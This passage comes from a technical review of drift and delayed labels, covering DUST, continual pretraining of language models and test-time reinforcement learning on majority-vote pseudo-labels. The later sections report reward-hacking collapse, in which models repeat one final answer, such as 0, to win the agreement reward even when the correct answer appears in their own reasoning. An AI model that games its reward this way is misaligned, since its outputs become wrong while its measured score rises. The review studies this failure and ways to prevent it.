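Zhong and colleagues' own method, DUST, has no rollback. It tries to avoid wrong pseudo-labels by using them only in regions where the inputs seem stable. For each new input, it compares nearby recent inputs with nearby older ones that have labels:

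Δ = n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) · (c₁ − c₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (c₁ − c₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of older and recent inputs, c₁ and c₂ are their averages, and Σ is their covariance. DUST accepts a pseudo-label only if it gets at least a fraction C^(Δ/k − 1) of the votes among labelled neighbours, where C is the number of classes and k is the value of Δ that would indicate significant drift.

Suppose there are two classes and a single feature with a variance of 1. With 50 older and 50 recent inputs whose averages differ by 0.3, Δ is 25 × 0.09 = 2.25. At the 5% level k is 3.84, so a pseudo-label needs 75% of the votes. If the averages were equal, it would need 50%, and if Δ exceeds k, no share is enough. When true labels arrive, DUST trains on all of them, then trains again on those from stable regions.

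| Average accuracy (%) | 22 synthetic streams | 11 real streams |
|---|---|---|
| SkipE-RNN (rollback) | 74.0 | 59.0 |
| SERMON (rollback) | 75.2 | 59.8 |
| MIPLOSC (correction) | 82.6 | 62.0 |
| Waiting, random forest | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| Waiting, neural network | 80.4 | 63.9 |
| DUST, random forest | 84.1 | 63.2 |
| DUST, neural network | 82.7 | 64.3 |
| No delay | 86.9 | 78.9 |

Both rollback methods did worse on average than waiting with either model in the table. On the real streams, they did slightly better than waiting with a single decision tree, which scored 58.2%. The models differ, so these figures don't isolate the effect of rollback, but they give little reason to prefer it. DUST scored 0.4 to 2.3 points higher than waiting with the same model. But on the real streams, the random forest with DUST recovered only about 7% of the accuracy lost to the delay and did slightly worse than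 waiting with a neural network.

DUST's test for stability also uses only inputs, so it can't detect a change in the labelling rule alone. Zhong and colleagues checked the test on SEA, a synthetic stream in which the inputs stayed uniform while the boundary moved, changing 16% of the labels. Only about 80% of the inputs that the test called stable were stable, whereas calling every input stable would have been right 84% of the time.

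DUST also had trouble with mixing drift, where old and new examples share the same regions, so it may give new examples the labels of old ones. Its gains on this kind of drift were statistically significant only with the neural network. Later training can gradually correct a network's weights, but it can't undo a decision tree's split based on a wrong label.

### Using late labels to decide

Late labels can be used to compare models as well as to train them. An engineer can run a model that waits for labels alongside an adapted copy, record both sets of predictions, and score them when the labels arrive. Suppose the two disagree on 100 of 1,000 images in a two-class task. If they were equally accurate, each would be right on about 50 of those. If the adapted copy is right on 65, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This comparison would have quickly ruled out test-time adaptation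 on FMoW and probably favoured it on Yearbook with a long delay.

However, the comparison describes the stream as it was when the images arrived. With a delay of 17 years, the choice of model during the change in hairstyles would have been based on portraits from before it. Waiting is the safer default when conditions change little within the delay, because there is less to gain from adapting and a failed adaptation can do more harm than the delay. If conditions change a lot within the delay, the model that waits for labels may be badly out of date, but old scores are also less reliable for predicting whether adaptation will help. A few labels obtained quickly for current inputs are then more useful than many late ones.

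Differences in how long labels take to arrive can also bias the comparison. *LARC* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether automated software jobs will succeed, fail or be cancelled. Each label arrives when the job finishes, so short jobs get their labels first, and the latest labels may not represent the jobs now starting. An engineer can avoid this by scoring only jobs that started long enough ago for nearly all of them to have finished, but this makes the delay longer.

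## Language models that learn from new text and from their own answers

A language model can train on new text without waiting for labels, because each word is the label for the words before it. A single web page therefore contains hundreds of labelled examples. When a country elects a new president, the labelling rule changes, since "the president is" should now have a different continuation, and newly published text contains the new label.

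New questions are harder to adapt a model to because they come without answers. Some researchers have done it by treating the model's most frequent answer to each question as the correct one.

### Training on each month's web pages

Continual pretraining means continuing a model's original training on newer text. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested it on 114 monthly snapshots of the web from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 110 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from the first month, then updated it on about 3 billion tokens for each later month. The alternative, retraining from scratch roughly every two years, took seven models and 2.6 times as many tokens in total.

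The table compares each method with a model trained on text from all the months at once. The figures are differences in log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A difference of 0.08 means perplexity is about 8% higher.

| Excess log-perplexity | Older months | Current month | Future months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| New text only, penalty on changing important weights | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 |
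| Half new text, half old | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Equal share from every month so far | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Half old text, falling learning rate | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Retraining about every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Training only on new text gave the best predictions for the current month but caused the most forgetting. The penalty, which resembles EATA's, prevented only a third of the forgetting, while replaying old text prevented nearly all of it. Giving every month an equal share leaves little room for new text, since by the hundredth month only 1% of the update comes from the current one. The last column shows how much worse predictions get when a model is out of date, which no method can avoid because none has trained on the future months.

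The half-and-half mixture with a falling learning rate matched or beat retraining in all three columns. However, by the end the updated model had seen twice as many tokens as the last retrained one. With equal token counts, its excess on older months was 0.025.

Replay helped with some subjects but not others. For the current month, replacing half the new text with old text lowered the excess from 0.030 to −0.008 on mathematics questions and from 0.070 to 0.038 on documentation for NumPy, a software library from 1995. But it raised the excess from −0.002 to 0.032 for PyTorch, a library from 2016, because much of the replayed text was older than the library.

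### Which old text to replay

A model may need to replay only a little old text to retain what it learned, if that text is well chosen. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports that a model kept a substantial amount of its earlier knowledge when only 10% of the training data was replayed, and that it forgot less when the replayed text covered a wide range of facts. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, found that forgetting varies between sources and over time, so they choose replay examples by how much the model has forgotten them.

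In *When to Review*, Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) repeated training examples on a schedule borrowed from flashcard software. An example that the model still predicts well returns after 1 training step, then 6, then about 15, while one it predicts badly returns at the next step. They updated two models on recent Wikipedia changes and tested them on 500 multiple-choice questions about the old text.

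| Accuracy on old facts (%) | Llama, 3 billion parameters | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 50.2 | 54.3 |
| New text only | 43.0 | 11.7 |
| With up to a fifth old text, chosen at random | 46.2 | 25.2 |
| With up to a fifth old text, scheduled | 51.6 | 49.0 |

The Llama results are more reliable. The questions imitate MMLU, which has four options per question, so guessing should score about 25%. TinyLlama fell to 11.7%, which suggests that it had partly lost the ability to answer in the required format, though it may also have forgotten facts.

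With text, an engineer can also check whether an update helped by holding back some of each month's pages and comparing the old and new models on them. This check was impossible in streams A and B. Li and colleagues chose their settings using only the first ten months, which someone running such a system could also do.

These labels record what people write, including their mistakes. They also don't help with a question whose answer nobody has published.

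### Rewarding the most common answer

For such questions, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, proposed test-time reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward. The reward usually depends on a known answer, but here it depends on a vote:

1. The model writes 64 solutions to a question, with some randomness so that they differ.
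2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the pseudo-label.
3. Each solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.
4. The model trains on 32 of the solutions, becoming more likely to write those with above-average rewards and less likely to write the others.

Suppose the model writes 16 solutions and 9 of them give the answer 12. The average reward is 9/16, or 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.50. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each of the 9 solutions gets a weight of +0.88 and each of the other 7 gets −1.13. The update is the same whether or not 12 is correct. If all 16 had agreed, every weight would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

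### Gains on mathematics questions

Zuo and colleagues trained each model on one benchmark's questions, without the answers, and then tested it on the same questions. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Accuracy before → after (%) | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
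| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on its own answers, it did almost as well on MATH-500 as when it trained on the true answers. Training on one benchmark also improved its results on the others, so it hadn't merely memorised its own answers.

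Part of the gain probably came from presenting answers better. Before training, a smaller Qwen model solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36% of the medium ones, so something other than mathematical ability was holding it back. After training, it solved 71% of the easiest problems, and its solutions were about a quarter as long. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. A model trained on 32 questions for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong still improved on AIME and AMC.

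A fairer baseline would be the majority answer from the model before this kind of training. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) compared majority answers before and after the training and found only limited gains.

More recent tests with held-out questions show that the gains depend on the subject. Hao, Duan and colleagues (2026) applied the method to four small models in *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies*. Accuracy on held-out MATH-500 questions rose by 4 to 15 points. On MMLU, which tests general knowledge, the change ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8.5.

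### When the vote helps

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one 60% of the time. The majority of 15 samples is then correct 79% of the time, and the majority of 65 about 95% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, these figures become 21% and 5%. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, give a general bound. If the model is right with probability ρ, the vote over m samples differs from the model's preferred answer with probability at most

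exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

More samples therefore make the vote more likely to pick the model's most probable answer, but that answer may still be wrong. Identifying wrong majorities generally requires outside information. With more than two possible answers, the correct one only needs to be the most common, so it can win with 30% of the votes if the wrong answers are scattered.

Training then strengthens whichever answer won. If p is the probability of the majority answer, He and colleagues show that a complete update would change it to

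p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If e^(1/β) is 2, each update doubles the odds of the majority answer, so 56% becomes 72%, then 84%, then 91%. Real training steps go only part of the way. He and colleagues prove that the probability approaches 100%, provided that the majority answer stays the same and each step makes it more likely.

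This can raise or lower accuracy. Suppose a model answers two-choice questions and is right 60% of the time on some and 40% on the rest. If 70% of the questions are of the first kind, average accuracy rises from 54% to 70%. If 40% are, it falls from 48% to 40%.

He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with its confidence as the reward instead of a vote. On 22 problems, training only raised the model's confidence in its first answer. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong.

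The formula treats each question separately, but training on one question affects others. In another test by He and colleagues, training on any of six problems with mostly wrong pseudo-labels led the model to solve two unrelated problems it had previously got wrong. This may help explain why, in one of Zuo and colleagues' tests, a model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points above the accuracy of its original majority votes.

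Zuo and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call a "lucky hit", for progress on hard questions. Early in training on AIME, only 37% of the pseudo-labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Even when the pseudo-label is wrong, a wrong answer that differs from it correctly gets no reward, and the model's wrong answers varied widely.

The 92% is weaker evidence than it seems, because most rewards can be right even when the vote picks a wrong answer. Suppose 3 of 16 solutions share a wrong answer, 2 have the correct one, and the other 11 each have a different wrong answer. The vote gives the right reward to those 11, or 69% of the solutions, but it encourages the 3 wrong solutions that agree and discourages both correct ones.

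### Longer training

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,400 competition problems, using a reward based on agreement among the model's own answers, and tested it on other problems. At first, accuracy rose as quickly as it did in training with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about twice its starting level, and then collapsed. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. The reward jumped as accuracy fell, because repeating one answer produces full agreement even when the answer is wrong.

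*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that, after 846 steps of training on science questions, answered 0 to both a question about a sugar solution and one about a spinning wheel. The correct answers, 68.4 grams and τ₀/k, appeared in its reasoning, but it replaced them with 0 at the end. All of its solutions agreed, so each got the full reward. The image classifiers in the earlier section collapsed in much the same way.

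The decline occurs across more than one model and setting. He et al. tested five rewards based on a model's own votes or confidence, and accuracy eventually fell in nearly every setting they tried. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Some rewards led to very short answers and others to repetitive text.

Accuracy can also stop improving without such obvious signs. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), agreement among the model's answers to AIME questions rose much faster when it was trained with voting than with true answers, but accuracy levelled off after about 125 steps. An engineer without labels could notice a model that answers 0 to everything, but one that confidently gives a different wrong answer to each question is much harder to detect.

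### Why more questions can make collapse more likely

He et al. trained a model for 600 steps on question sets of different sizes. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 questions but collapsed with 512 or more.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a simple model of N questions, each with two possible answers. The model's preference on question i is

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

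where uᵢ affects only that question and v affects all of them, like a general habit of answering 0. Each uᵢ learns only from its own question, while v learns from every question. With more questions, each uᵢ settles more slowly, so a small random bias in v has longer to grow. Collapse becomes likely when N exceeds about

ln(1/δ) / (λ² · G)

where δ is the size of the initial bias and G is smaller for a more confident model. With λ = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and three samples per question, the limit is about 900 questions if the model gives its preferred answer 62% of the time, and about 3,400 if it does so 70% of the time. Above 79%, a small shared bias shrinks instead of growing.

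In a small neural network, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. But predictions from the network's initial state were poor and underestimated how often it would collapse.

Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 soon answers each one the same way every time, and the updates stop. A deployed model keeps receiving questions that it still answers inconsistently, so its stream probably resembles the large training sets more than the small benchmarks.

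### Ways to prevent collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. Holding out 1% of the problems with their true answers was enough to stop training near the peak. Taking all the pseudo-labels from the original model, instead of updating them, kept training stable and gave similar accuracy. Training only on the third of the problems with the strongest agreement also prevented collapse over three passes through the data, and required no true answers.

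Training can also include a few true answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model judged its own solutions instead of voting, and its accuracy eventually collapsed too. Including true answers for 1% of the questions kept training stable.

Another approach rewards rare answers to keep the model's answers varied. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, found that this prevented collapse on MATH-500 and made it more likely that at least one of 32 solutions was correct, but lowered the accuracy of single answers. They also prove that a bonus that treats all answers alike can't correct a wrong majority answer.

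Correcting a popular wrong answer requires information from outside the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes getting this information by checking solutions with an external tool. The language model in the brain implant had a similar role, but a tool that checks a calculation has a much firmer basis for its corrections than a model that judges which sentence is likely.

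### Fixed questions and real drift

Most of these experiments use a fixed set of questions, with no drift over time. Maharana and colleagues make the same criticism in their survey, and Zuo and colleagues left continuously arriving data for future work. The results show that a model can improve on a new set of questions without being given the answers, but not that it can keep up as the questions change.

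Hao and colleagues came closer by training one small model on mathematics, then general knowledge, then medicine, for 3,000 steps in total. With earlier methods, including TTRL, the model lost more of what it had learned at the start. Their own method takes votes from slightly altered copies of the model instead of repeated samples from one. With this method, the model forgot more slowly, though its mathematics score still declined after the switch from mathematics. The test covered only abrupt changes between three fixed datasets, so it provides little evidence about incremental or mixing drift.

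The correct answers in these datasets also never change. If a model last trained before an election is asked who the president is, nearly all of its 64 samples may name the previous president. Training on the majority vote would then reinforce the outdated answer, or leave it unchanged if the samples were unanimous. Training on recent news could correct it.
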